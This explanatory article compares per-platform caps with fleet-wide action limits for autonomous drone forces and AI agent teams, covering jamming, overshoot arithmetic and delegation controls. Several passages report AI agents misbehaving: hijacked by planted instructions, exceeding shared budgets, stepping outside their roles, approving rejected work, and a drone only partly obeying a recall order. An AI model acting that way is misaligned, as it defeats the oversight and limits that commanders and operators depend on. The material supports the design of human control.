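# Fleet-Level and Per-Platform Action Limits for Distributed Autonomous Forces

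## Autonomous fleets, action limits and jamming

An action limit caps how much an autonomous military force may do before a human has to decide again. The force might be three drones over a trench or several hundred aircraft, boats and launchers running on shared software, and the limit might apply to shots, strikes or a damage score. A commander can set a limit for each machine or for the force as a whole, and the two have different effects once there are many machines and the radio between them is unreliable.

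A platform is one drone, vehicle, vessel or launcher that can act on its own. A planner is software that decides which platforms do what. A force may run several planners. The fleet is every platform and planner whose actions should count toward one total. It need not be a "swarm", a word that manufacturers and journalists use for almost any group of drones.

An action's charge is the amount of a limit it uses up. In the simplest scheme, every action has a charge of one unit. The charge can instead be a score for the action's effect, so that hitting a bridge has a higher charge than hitting a truck. A per-platform cap limits the actions or effects of one platform, and that platform's own computer can check it without outside help. A fleet limit covers the total actions or effects of the whole fleet over a stated period, such as one mission or one night. No platform can work out that total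 from its own actions alone. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), a simulation study of AI agents that make purchases, draws the same distinction between a cap on each call and a budget for everything the agents spend together.

### Why anyone wants a limit

One reason for action limits is speed. When Auterion (2026), a drone-software company based in Virginia, announced a live-fire test in January, its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said the aim was to get from decision to impact faster than the enemy can react. If both sides field software like that, a strike, a counter-strike and the reply to it could all happen before any commander has a clear report of the first strike. This is an inference from the speeds involved, not from a recorded exchange. Limits let people make the decision early, while they still have time to think about it.

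Putting a person in charge of the fleet helps only if that person can keep up. *GURU* (2026), a paper on supervising teams of machines, describes field studies from OFFSET, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that planned for teams of up to 250 air and ground robots. One person supervised 100 robots of mixed types, but the supervisor's measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

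The other main reason is that an opponent reacts to the total damage it suffers. A government that has lost twelve radar sites in a night has to judge whether this was a raid or the start of a war, and whether one drone hit all twelve or twelve drones hit one each makes little difference to that judgement. Yet most arms control treaties address individual weapons, while the harm a swarm does is collective, as Verbruggen (2021) pointed out in *Drone swarms*. Similarly, the law of war treats each attack as the product of one discrete decision, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. Diplomats at the United Nations have at least mentioned numbers of engagements in a text.

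Autonomous drones can also simply make mistakes. In June 2026 the Pentagon ran a trial under Swarm Forge, its competition for autonomous drone swarms, in which drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the operating area. A defence official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training with white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of a Bloomberg report. Human commanders rejected the proposals. Drones that run copies of one program are likely to repeat its mistakes. A fleet limit would not have corrected the software, but it can restrict how often drones repeat a mistake when no human is there to reject their proposals.

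### What fleets do in 2026

Groups of armed drones that coordinate with each other in combat are still small. The best-documented ones use software from Swarmer, a company working with Ukrainian units. According to an autumn 2025 Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2025), one unit had used the software in more than 100 operations, typically with three drones, and other units had flown up to eight. Swarmer had tested groups of 25 and was planning for more than 100. A common group had one reconnaissance drone and two strike drones, and three people ran the mission, compared with nine without the software.

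*Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a swarm whose operator sets a target zone, looks at video from the reconnaissance drone and orders the strike. The software then determines when each bomber acts, based on its distance from the target, battery and remaining munitions. The bombers keep attacking until they recognise the target as destroyed, so the stopping rule depends on the state of the target rather than a count of actions.

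According to the same article, Swarmer's software is designed for up to 690 drones. Kryzhanivska gives 690 as the limit on simultaneous connections as of February 2025, so the figure describes the software's capacity rather than the size of a fleet that anyone has flown. Fink and Westlake (2026), writing in *NATO Drones* for Swarmer and a partner firm, report that the software has supported over 100,000 missions since April 2024, but they don't break that total down by the number of drones on each mission.

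*The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a July 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, finds no use of swarms in Ukraine on any meaningful scale. *Drone Swarms Go to War* calls them a battlefield staple there, but the RUSI commentary is the better guide because it is more recent and defines swarms as drones that react collectively to new situations. It describes current practice as one operator with many platforms. Operation Spiderweb, the 2025 Ukrainian strike on Russian bombers, used 117 partly autonomous drones, and RUSI calls it only "swarm-like". Auterion's drones have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine by Meier's count, but InternetUA reports that they act there one at a time.

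Autonomous fleets also carry cargo. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo flights at the front in November. An operator marks an area on a map, the system plans routes that keep the drones from colliding, and a person takes manual control only in the last minutes.

The most autonomous case is older and much cruder. In 2024 a Ukrainian manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, sent ten quadcopters toward the front near Bakhmut with AI choosing the targets, and at least two Russian soldiers died. The drones had no video feed. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The public account rests largely on his word, and Small Wars Journal (2026) qualifies its reading with "if true". The journal adds that this was a one-off test and that Ukraine's rules prohibit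 fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Kokhanovskyy wants those rules changed and is building a 64-drone interceptor battery that needs a human only at the last step.

American demonstrations are better documented and more tightly controlled. In the January 2026 Auterion test at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator commanded three armed drones against three inflatable tanks at once. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the strikes, while the software handled navigation, formation and the final approach. At a later showing on a Maryland farm, which InternetUA also describes, an operator picked five patches of pixels on the camera image of a real tank and pressed one button. Five drones with chalk charges then flew the last 200 metres by themselves.

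Larger groups exist mainly in trials and plans. Auterion has flown two groups of 11 at once. Rozouvan, in *Auterion's Nemyx software capable of supporting hundreds of UAVs in swarm*, reports a group of at least 20 in late 2025. Karpenko (2026), in *Swarms of autonomous AI drones could soon become a mass weapon*, relays a report from The Times for a Russian state broadcaster. It says that at least six European companies are testing 18 drones per operator, American contractors are networking more than 100, and the Pentagon is working on a "swarm of swarms" of up to 500. *500 Drones in a Shipping Container* (2026), from the defence blog MiGFlug, gives the same figure of 500 for a DARPA call for proposals. Neither source is strong, and both present 500 as a goal.

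The Swarm Forge programme asks for only four drones in the air at once, but its requirement for multiple vendors matters more for action limits than the number of drones. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes the solicitation as calling for command software and autonomy from several vendors, not just different airframes from one. A limit on such a fleet would have to hold across planners written by different companies.

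### Launched together, or talking to each other

*China's latest drone spectacle transformed the night sky* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a Chinese light show flew a record 33,615 drones in June 2026. That is far more than any military figure above, but it is almost no evidence of coordination, because drones in such shows usually fly preprogrammed paths. Verbruggen noted that the drones in the 2018 Winter Olympics display did not interact at all, and that an operator can likewise send one command to many drones at once without any of them communicating with each other.

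The alternative is a group whose machines exchange messages and adjust their actions in response. Auterion's swarm software, Nemyx, runs on every drone in the group. In an interview that MEXC reposted, Meier says the drones send each other information including their relative positions, a "heartbeat" signal that shows a drone is still working, and the target each one is heading for. If one drone is lost, another takes over its target. The drones could also send each other a running total of actions.

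Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet — But They Could*, apply a stricter standard for swarming. They imagine two forces of 500 drones. In the first, a single operator runs pre-scripted formations and each drone picks a nearby enemy for itself. In the second, the drones keep one shared picture over short-range links and assign targets one to one, even while jamming cuts them off from headquarters. Bates and Quick said they had seen no evidence of the second kind anywhere. Bates runs a company that sells software for it, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction is sound because intelligence on board each drone does not give the group an agreed record of anything.

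Drones can keep a common count only if they exchange messages, either through a central hub or over a mesh, in which they pass messages among themselves. Fraunhofer's *Innovation From Above* (2026) explains that operators of civilian drone groups have generally controlled them centrally over mobile networks, and that its researchers are building a decentralised mesh because it is less open to interference. The ten Ukrainian drones near Bakhmut had no communication link, so none of them could have known how many times the other nine had struck. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) reported in October that Russia now uses mesh radios in the long-range drones that attack Kyiv.

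### What jamming does

A radio receiver picks one signal out of background noise. A jammer adds noise by transmitting on the same frequencies, strongly enough that the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. Jamming doesn't damage the equipment, and the link comes back when the jammer stops or the drone flies out of its range.

Jamming depends on how strong the jammer's signal is at the receiver compared with the signal it is meant to block, so distance matters a great deal. Meier says in the MEXC piece that a jammer needs little power to cut a nearby drone off from an operator many miles away, and far more to cut it off from another drone flying close beside it. He is selling the product, but his claim follows from ordinary physics. A jammer also has a limited reach. *Drone MANET Communications in Contested Environments*, from the software vendor TETCOS, reports a simulation in which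 jamming degraded the four drones inside the jammer's circle and left the other ten unaffected. A jammed fleet may therefore lose contact with its commander while its drones stay in contact with each other, or it may split, with some members in contact and others not.

Both sides in Ukraine work constantly to get around jamming. Molloy's study for the Australian Army, *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, records that the control links of small attack drones were mainly at 868 and 915 megahertz in 2023 and then spread across roughly 300 to 1,200 megahertz, a wider range than the available jammers could cover. Many links now hop rapidly between frequencies. Some drones are controlled through an optical fibre that they unspool behind them, so they have no radio control link to jam.

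Jamming of satellite navigation is a different attack. It drowns out GPS and similar signals, so the drone loses its position but can still send and receive messages. European Security & Defence (2022) lists several substitutes for these signals: inertial sensors, matching camera images against a stored map, or taking a position from other members of the group. The magazine names the network as the significant vulnerability of a swarm. People often confuse the two attacks. Ukraine's defence ministry calls its cargo drones invulnerable to electronic warfare because they fly without GPS. That claim is too strong because, by the ministry's own description, they also depend on secure communications.

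A third problem is forged messages, which arrive intact but carry false information, such as a report that drone 4 has fired twice when it has not fired at all. Cryptographic signatures let a receiver reject forgeries, but they do not help when jamming blocks messages.

Jamming is also much of the reason that armies want autonomy. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* presents AI-equipped swarms as a way around an enemy skilled at blocking the signals between drones and their pilots. In July 2026 a Russian drone with no link to any operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia; Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. Jamming therefore leads forces to hand decisions to their machines and also stops those machines from reporting what they have done. A core concern of *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military AI,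 is how armed drones behave when they have lost their swarm or its leader.

### Eight drones

In a hypothetical example, eight drones take off on one mission. Each has a per-platform cap of 5 units, and each strike uses one unit. The commander has set a fleet limit of 25 units for the mission. The drones can exchange messages when they launch, but there is a jammer somewhere along the route.

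## Why a limit on each platform does not limit the total

Each of the eight drones has a cap of 5 units, so the fleet's total can reach 40, but the commander's limit for the fleet is 25. The fleet can therefore exceed its limit by 15 units even if every drone obeys its own cap. The amount by which the actual total exceeds the fleet limit is called the overshoot.

### The arithmetic

If n platforms each have a cap of c, the total can reach n × c. If the caps differ, it can reach their sum. Caps alone therefore hold a fleet to a limit of B only when they add up to B or less. When they add up to more, the fleet will exceed B if every platform uses its whole cap, as each is permitted to do. A cap of 3 would be low enough for the eight drones, since 8 × 3 is 24. The caps would then be shares of a fixed total, which has its own drawbacks.

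The guarantee also depends on the fleet keeping the same members. A ninth drone with a cap of 3 raises the possible total to 27. The n in the formula is the total number of platforms that take part during the period, not the number in the air at one moment. If a commander keeps eight drones flying all night and replaces each twice, 24 drones take part and the possible total is 72. A drone that lands for a fresh battery and restarts its counter at zero has the same effect as a new drone.

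Adding platforms can make a safe fleet unsafe even if the cap on each platform stays the same. In the purchasing simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget*, limits on each software agent kept 10 agents within a fixed overall tolerance, but 1,000 agents under the same limits reached 48 times that tolerance. The multiple depends on the simulation's settings and is not a forecast for drones, but the direction of the effect applies to any fleet that grows while its overall limit stays the same.

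Legal texts also need to specify whether a limit applies to each weapon or to all the weapons in an operation together. A draft by the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would have states restrict the scale of an operation, including "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously". That wording could mean either, and for a large fleet the two readings would allow very different numbers of engagements. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a newer version dated 5 June 2026, so the December wording may not be current.

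### One event, many drones

If 100 drones each have a cap of 2 engagements, the caps allow up to 200 engagements in total, so they don't guarantee that the fleet stays within a limit of 40. An ordinary mission has no common trigger, meaning one event or message that makes many platforms act at the same time. Most drones never meet a target, each engages 0.2 times on average, and what one drone does doesn't affect the others. The total therefore averages about 20. Each drone's count has a variance of about 0.19, so the total has a variance of about 19 and a standard deviation of about 4.4. A total above 40 is more than four standard deviations above the average and would occur in fewer than one mission in 10,000. A commander who reviewed the mission logs could reasonably conclude that the caps were keeping the fleet within its limit.

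Then all 100 drones respond to the same thing, such as a real convoy that they can all detect or a false report that they all accept. Each drone uses both of its engagements, so the total is 200, five times the limit, although no drone has broken its cap.

Even if the trigger reaches only 12 drones, the expected total is about 42, because those 12 use 24 engagements and the other 88 add about 18 at their usual rate. Lowering the cap to 1 still allows 100 engagements in the worst case, so putting the same whole-number cap above zero on every drone cannot guarantee a total of 40 or less. To guarantee that limit with per-drone caps, the commander would have to give 40 drones one engagement each and the other 60 none.

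Rare triggers are also easy to miss in testing. If one mission in 100 has such a trigger, the long-run average rises only from 20 engagements to about 22, and a test campaign of 100 missions has a 37 percent chance of including no trigger.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers, prove a general form of this contrast in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They model the harm from each AI agent as the sum of its own errors and a shock common to all the agents. As the fleet grows, the agents' own errors average out but the common shock remains. They measure the result by expected shortfall, which is the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 percent of missions. If the drone figures are put into their formula, with a trigger in one mission out of 100, the average over the worst 5 percent settles at 0.56 engagements per drone however large the fleet grows,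 compared with 0.22 over all missions. It stays that high because trigger missions, at 2 engagements per drone, make up a fifth of the worst 5 percent. Without a trigger, it would fall towards 0.2 as the fleet grew. Nagaraj and Lee write about finance, and their parameters are illustrative. Their mathematics applies to drones only to the extent that drones share a shock.

Records of software agents suggest that such shocks can be strong. *The Irreversibility Budget* analyzes 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, testers plant a hidden instruction in material that agents read while working on unrelated tasks. The paper treats all runs that met the same planted instruction as one fleet. On average, 84 percent of a fleet produced the same external effect, such as a payment or a deletion, and even the least affected fleet reached 48 percent. The runs were separate,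 so the agents could not have copied each other. On ordinary tasks, too, an agent's effect depended on the task rather than on the agent. The testers wrote the planted instructions to hijack agents, so 84 percent is a poor guide to everyday operation, but an opponent in a war would have the same aim.

For weapons, the evidence is thinner. Small Wars Journal compares today's systems with the Patriot air-defence battery that shot down a British Tornado jet in 2003. That fault was in a single battery's identification system, but a fault in a shared AI model would recur in every node that runs it. The comparison is commentary, not a test, though the white pickups in the Swarm Forge trial suggest the same problem. A cap on the one battery would have limited the damage in 2003, but the same cap on each of 50 systems that share a fault allows 50 times as much damage in total.

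A single event can trigger too many attacks without any fault in the drones. If a convoy drives into view of 100 drones, each drone's attack may meet every standard its designers set. But if the commander allowed for only 40 engagements, 100 attacks still exceed the fleet's limit.

### Planners that spread the work

A planner searches for an assignment of platforms that reaches a goal within the rules. If the rules cap the effect of each platform, and the goal requires a larger effect than one cap allows, only assignments that divide the effect among several platforms will pass. This can happen without malice or a software fault. Similarly, a haulage firm can split a heavy load between trucks so that each stays within its weight limit, while the total weight remains the same.

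The figure of less than one mission in 10,000 assumes that the 100 drones act independently, so it offers little assurance when a planner coordinates them. If 60 engagements serve the planner's objective and the caps permit 200, the planner can assign all 60. Lower caps make it spread the engagements over more platforms, and they stop it only when the fleet has too few platforms to carry out all 60, which happens when n × c is less than 60.

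The planner could also exceed the fleet limit because a programmer has written only the caps into its rules, so the software does not rate a plan lower for exceeding that limit. Several planners from different companies could each stay well below 40 and exceed it together. *The Irreversibility Budget* gives the splitting of one effect into small pieces, along with common triggers, as a basic reason why per-agent caps fail.

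### Sahoo's collective budget

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes both kinds of limit for military AI agents. Each action that an agent takes through its software tools has a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it would be to undo. Reading a database scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The agent keeps a running sum of its scores:

I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

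Here ι(a) is the score of action a, and t is the number of actions so far. The commander sets an "irreversibility budget" for the agent. When the running sum reaches this budget, the agent has to pause and ask a human to authorise more. Agents also have to show the commander their planned actions and the projected sum, so that a person can step in earlier. This matters because, under the rule as Sahoo writes it, an agent at 4.9 out of 5.0 can still take an action that scores 1 and end at 5.9 before it has to pause.

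For a group of M agents, Sahoo adds a collective budget, which limits the total of their running sums. Controls on each agent are "necessary but not sufficient", in Sahoo's words, because many agents can each use a small budget and together cause a large, irreversible effect.

The example of eight drones with 5 units each and 25 together takes its numbers from Sahoo's worked scenario, in which the drones are on a surveillance mission at a contested river crossing and the units are irreversibility scores rather than strikes. The individual budgets add up to 40, so only the collective budget can hold the group to 25. If five drones used their full individual budgets, they would use up the collective budget and leave the other three with nothing.

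At minute 23 of the scenario, an adversary feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target, and three drones accept it. Because this trigger is shared by only three drones, they can use at most 15 units, which is within the fleet limit of 25. If six drones had accepted the data, they could have used 30 units without any drone exceeding its own budget. At minute 28, the commander tells all the drones to disregard the target. Two of the three comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time away from the area, and it uses more of its budget to reposition and transmit.

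Neither budget runs out in this scenario. The lowest figure Sahoo gives for the remaining irreversibility budget is 71 percent, meaning 1.45 of 5.0 units have been used. Even if all eight drones had used that much, the group's total would be 11.6 out of 25. A separate score for the quality of human control restrains the drones instead. It falls to 0.58, and all eight drones may then take only reversible actions until the commander has dealt with the false data. The scenario is an illustration with numbers Sahoo chose, not a test, and it doesn't show a collective budget stopping any action.

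The formula also gives no way for any one drone to learn the collective sum, which adds up eight numbers stored on eight different drones. *The Irreversibility Budget* raises a different objection to Sahoo's proposal, which is that simple addition suits a few agents under close human supervision, but not a dense fleet in which agents can split up their effects or misreport them.

### Why independent checks cannot protect a shared budget

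In *Global Coherence*, Xin Heng (2026) of the company Tote AI states the problem formally for teams of software agents that share a budget B, such as a number of tool calls, test runs or dollars. Heng's proposition is that when each agent tracks only its own use, two agents can each use an amount that is valid from the same starting point, but the two amounts together exceed B. If B is 10 and nothing has been used, each of two agents may validly use 6, for a total of 12.

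Each agent's own check lets it use up to B. If two agents each use B, neither has made a mistake, but together they use 2B, which is more than B. This proof does not depend on how intelligent the agents are, so better models cannot remove the problem.

Heng also proves that a decision-maker can guarantee a valid action only if all the situations it cannot tell apart have at least one valid action in common. Suppose one of the eight drones has struck 3 times and has heard nothing from the other seven. They may have struck 10 times, for a total of 13, which leaves room for another strike, or 22 times, for a total of 25, which reaches the limit. The drone's own records are the same either way, so the only action valid in both cases is to hold fire. A drone that follows this rule never breaks the limit, but it leaves up to 12 permitted strikes unused.

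With working radios, the drones can share their separate counts and add them up to get the total. But sharing counts does not by itself keep the total within the limit. In Heng's example, both agents could have read the correct balance, zero spent out of 10, just before each spent 6, so the balance they had read was out of date by the time they acted.

Heng gives two main remedies. A central ledger can check the total at the moment of each action and block any action that would take it above B. Or the agents can have fixed quotas that add up to B, the exception in the arithmetic above. Both work because neither relies on an agent's judgement to decide whether the next action goes ahead.

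### Teams that could see the count

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work across organisations, argues against relying on capable agents to restrain themselves, even if they know the total. It reasons that an organisation whose agents hold back soon loses out to others whose agents don't, so the controls have to be enforceable. That reasoning fits rivals who draw on one reservoir better than it fits drones under one commander, which have no reason to compete with each other for strikes.

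Heng tested the question on agents that shared one task instead of competing. Heng used TeamBench (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a set of coordination tests for AI agents built around three roles. The Planner reads the full requirements but cannot change files. The Executor changes files and runs commands but gets only a short brief. The Verifier compares the result with the requirements and gives the final verdict. Operating-system permissions enforce this division, so no agent can do the whole job alone.

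For the main comparison, Heng used a task that allowed the whole team 20 command runs. Every agent used the model gpt-6-sol. Some teams worked as usual, some could see a live count of the commands used, and some worked under a program that refused the 21st command. A single agent with the same budget served as a reference. Heng ran each arrangement five times.

| Arrangement | Runs that exceeded 20 commands | Commands used |
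|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72, median 70 |
| Team that saw the live count | 4 of 5 | median 29 |
| Team with an enforced limit | 0 of 5 | exactly 20 in every run |
| Single agent | 0 of 5 | 20 or fewer |

The live count cut the median from 70 commands to 29, which is still 45 percent over the limit. That could be too much for a fleet whose limit exists to keep a raid from looking like the start of a war.

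Five runs per arrangement is a small sample. Four out of five teams exceeding the limit is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28 percent to over 99 percent, and these results come from one model on one task. The difference between showing the limit and enforcing it is still unlikely to be chance (p = 0.024 in Heng's analysis). No team exceeded the enforced limit, but that was certain in advance because the program could not let a 21st command through. The runs did show that the refusals, up to 32 in a single run, did not ruin the work. Teams with the enforced limit averaged a partial score of 0.874, compared with 0.860 for ordinary teams.

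An earlier round of Heng's experiment shows how enforcement can fail. The program counted entries in the task's internal ledger, but the limit that mattered was on shell commands. The program made no difference to the results, and teams ran between 22 and 67 commands against the limit of 20.

Kim and colleagues had already found a similar gap between instructing agents and constraining them. Verifiers made 256 attempts to edit code, which was the Executor's job, when only the written prompt assigned the roles, and 72 when permissions were in place. Verifiers also approved 49 percent of the submissions that an automatic grader rejected, which is a reason to doubt that adding an AI agent to watch the others could replace a hard limit.

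All these agents are language models that run commands on a computer, and the software on an armed drone may behave quite differently. An agent loses little when a shell command is refused, but a unit may lose its position when a strike is refused, so the finding that refusals did no harm is the least likely to carry over. Still, drones that only broadcast a running total to each other would be in much the same situation as the teams that saw the live count, because each drone would have a recent figure but nothing on board to stop it from pushing the total over the limit.

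### What per-platform caps do well

Per-platform caps are worth having even when they can't limit the total, partly because they are simple. A cap in software needs a counter and a rule that blocks the next action. Some caps need no software. A drone that carries two bombs cannot drop three, and a drone that destroys itself on its target can strike only once, even if its code is faulty.

Engineers can also test a per-drone cap thoroughly. A cap of 5 allows six possible counts, from 0 to 5, and engineers can try them all with one drone on a workbench. Eight such drones have 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible combinations of counts, and a test of a fleet limit also has to account for messages that arrive late or never.

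Jamming does not affect the caps, so they may be the only limits that still work as designed until the commander can reach the fleet again.

A cap on each drone also limits what a single malfunctioning drone can do. If one of the eight drones starts to treat everything it detects as a target, it stops after 5 strikes, and the other seven still have up to 20 of the fleet's 25 units. With only a fleet limit, the faulty drone could use all 25 units without exceeding that limit, leaving none for the other seven. A fleet limit therefore works better with a cap on each drone, and Sahoo's proposal includes both.

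Per-platform caps are enough for some fleets. A typical Ukrainian group with two strike drones carries too few munitions to exceed any likely limit. With drones that destroy themselves on impact, a commander who wants at most 40 strikes can launch 40 drones. This n × c bound, with c equal to 1, requires no messages and holds as long as nobody launches more.

A force often has good reason to send more drones than it intends to use, because the enemy will shoot some down and nobody knows in advance which will end up near a target. In the 100-drone example, if only a fifth find a target, those 20 must each use both of their engagements to reach the 40 the commander allowed. Sending 40 drones with one engagement each would keep the total within the limit, but at the same rate only 8 would find a target.

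## Which platforms and actions are counted together

A limit of 25 units for "the fleet" means little until the commander has decided which drones belong to the fleet and what uses up a unit. The fleet could be the drones that took off together, or everything the state has in the air. This choice matters as much as the number, because anyone who wants to get around the limit can usually regroup drones more easily than tamper with a counter.

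### Where to draw the boundary

Suppose the eight drones from the earlier example, each with a cap of 5 units, share one launch, one operator and one mission order. The total is 25 under any boundary, because every boundary includes all eight drones.

The commander then splits the eight drones into two launches of four and gives each launch its own operator and mission order. The drones and targets stay the same. But if the limit applies to each launch group, each group gets its own allowance of 25. Four drones capped at 5 each can use only 20 of that, so the total rises from 25 to 40. A limit on each operator or mission fails in the same way. A limit on each commander would keep the total at 25.

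Next, a second commander in the same theatre launches another eight drones as a single group, and a third commander does the same in another theatre. The table gives the total number of actions all these drones may take in the same period.

| The limit of 25 applies to each | Eight drones in one group | The same eight, split in two | Eight more under a second commander | Eight more in a second theatre |
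|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch group, operator or mission | 25 | 40 | 65 | 90 |
| Commander | 25 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Theatre | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| State | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If extra drones join an existing group instead, the total does not change. With 16 drones in one group, the per-platform caps alone would allow 80 units, but the fleet limit still holds the group to 25. So a fleet limit works well when a group grows but badly when a force forms more groups.

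A limit on each launch group is the easiest to enforce, because the crew knows the members at take-off and the drones start within radio range of each other. It is also the easiest to evade, since a second launch brings a second allowance. A limit on each operator fits the way control software works, but operators change shifts and hand drones over in flight. The units a drone has already used must then stay on the first operator's account, while the count against the drone's own cap moves with the drone. If the handover resets either count, drones can exceed the limit. A limit on each mission depends on how orders are written, because a commander can split one mission into two orders.

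Commanders are harder to add quickly, and armies already hold them responsible for what their units do. But every commander has a superior, so a per-commander limit has to specify the level of command. A limit of 25 strikes for each company commander allows many more strikes in total than a limit of 25 for the whole brigade.

Counting actions across a whole theatre or state comes closest to how an opponent counts them. A government that has lost twelve radar sites in a night probably can't tell which company launched the drones, and has little reason to care. But unrelated missions then draw on the same 25 units. A raid in the north can leave none for the defence of a bridge in the south, and the two missions have to keep a common count over long distances, where radio contact is least reliable.

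A limit meant to contain a shared software error should cover every drone running that version of the software, whoever launched it. None of the six boundaries groups drones this way. The drones that proposed attacking white pickups in the Swarm Forge trial made an error that could occur in any unit running the same program. A limit based on software version would cover drones under different commanders, and a supplier's update could, in an afternoon, change which drones it covers.

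### What uses up a unit

In the Maryland demonstration of Auterion's software, one operator pressed one button and five drones flew at one tank. That is one action when counting decisions or targets, but five when counting munitions. The difference is larger for Swarmer's bombers, which keep attacking until they recognise the target as destroyed. If their cameras fail to recognise a wreck, a limit on targets does not cap the number of munitions they may use against it.

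The right count depends on the limit's purpose. A commander should count targets or effects if the main worry is how the other side will react, and munitions if it is stray weapons. In either case, counting when the drone releases the weapon is safer than waiting for a confirmed hit, because a drone that has lost contact or blown itself up can't report what happened. Counting at release includes misses, so the fleet may have to stop before it has had all the effect it was permitted.

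If a nightly limit of 25 strikes resets at midnight, a fleet can make 25 strikes at 11:50 p.m. and 25 more at 12:10 a.m. A rolling window, which applies the limit to any 24-hour period, prevents this but requires the fleet to record the time of every action, not just a running total.

### Limits inside limits

A commander can set limits at several levels at once. The eight drones could have caps of 5 units each, a limit of 15 for each group of four, and a limit of 25 for the force. A strike may go ahead only if there is room at all three levels. If the first group has used 15 units and the second has used 8, every drone in the first group has to stop striking, and only the second group can use the force's remaining 2 units.

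The two group limits add up to 30, so they can't guarantee that the force stays within its limit of 25. They do stop one group from using the whole force limit, and if a fault affects only one group, that group can use at most 15 units. If the commander lowered the group limits to 12 and 13, they would keep the force within 25 by themselves, but neither group could use what the other had left over.

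Levels don't have to be nested. A drone can belong to one brigade and run a program that drones in five brigades share. For every set of platforms S that has a limit B(S), whether or not it is nested in another, the total charges of its members over the period must not exceed B(S). Each action counts against every set that its platform belongs to, and is blocked if it would put any of them over its limit. Adding sets gives more protection, but it also means more counts have to be correct at the moment of a strike, and checking several at once is a separate problem for a shared account.

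### Agents that create agents

These limits depend on somebody having a list of the members. Unlike a drone, the software that directs it can copy itself. A planner may start sub-planners to work on parts of a task, and each of them may start more.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal and technical scheme for this problem called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). The scheme was written mainly for companies and government departments, but its definition of an AI agent includes autonomous drones and weapons. AULA registers every agent and ties it to a legal person who is responsible for it. An agent and all the agents it has created form a "collection", whose authority comes from that one person.

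Before an agent creates another, a software checkpoint checks the request against a policy that people wrote in advance. The policy limits how many agents the agent may create and for what purpose, how long the chain of delegation may grow, and which machines the new agents may run on. It also caps each new agent's permissions and spending. No new agent can have broader permissions than its creator.

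Such inherited ceilings are in effect per-platform caps, and they have the same weakness. Suppose a planner with an allowance of 5 strikes may create three sub-planners, each of which may create three more, all with an allowance of 5. That makes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 planners, which may order 65 strikes between them. One more generation brings the totals to 40 planners and 200 strikes, with every planner still within its own ceiling.

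AULA therefore adds a second document, which sets aggregate ceilings for the collection as a whole. These ceilings apply to the total, "which no instrument for a single replicant measures", as Blycha and colleagues write. A replicant is an agent that another agent has created. Under an aggregate ceiling of 25, the planners may order at most 25 strikes in total, whether there are 13 of them or 40.

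AULA also limits the rate of requests for human approval across the whole collection. Thirteen agents can send a supervisor thirteen times as many questions as one, and the DARPA field studies showed how soon a supervisor of many robots becomes overloaded. When the collection exceeds the limit, the checkpoint narrows what the agents may do, or stops them from creating more agents, until the responsible person has caught up. An agent may not approve a request from an agent it created, because that would leave the decision to the group the person is supposed to oversee.

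AULA is so far only a design. Blycha and colleagues leave testing to later simulations, which are to compare equal rules for every agent with master controls over the collection. They also concede that no registry can stop someone from copying an openly available model onto unregistered hardware. That gap matters less inside an armed force, where an unregistered planner can do little damage if every drone refuses its orders.

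Drones that carry smaller drones and release them in flight raise the same question in hardware. If the carrier counts as one platform with a cap of 5, and each of the six drones it releases has its own cap of 5, a single launch raises the total allowance from 5 units to 35. Counting the smaller drones' actions against the carrier's cap prevents this increase.

### Planners that cooperate without a link

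AULA's collection includes only agents whose authority comes from the same person. Two planners under separate commands therefore belong to different collections, even though they can work together.

Suppose an artillery planner and a drone planner answer to different commanders but use the same surveillance data. The drone planner's software scores plans by how many drones survive. Plans that send drones in just after a barrage score well, because the enemy's radar crews are still under cover, so the software starts timing its strikes that way. Nobody ordered this, and the planners have exchanged no messages. In one night, 25 strikes from each planner land on the same air-defence network. Each planner has kept to its own limit, but the enemy has taken 50 strikes that look like one coordinated operation.

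This scenario is hypothetical, but it requires only two optimisers and a shared picture. Blycha and colleagues would compare the records of many checkpoints to detect coordinated conduct and trace it to the people responsible. However, this method can find a pattern only after it has formed, and by then some of the strikes have landed.

The alternative is to group actions by target. A force could count every strike on that air-defence network in any 24-hour period, whichever planner ordered it, without having to prove that the planners cooperated. Both commands would then have to report to a shared count before acting, which would give them the formal link they lacked. Someone would also have to decide where one air-defence network ends and the next begins.

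### Two rules from finance

Financial regulators have dealt with split totals for decades, and two US rules show what is needed to count the parts together. Because both rules apply mainly to people and companies, they are evidence about how to define a total, not about how weapons behave.

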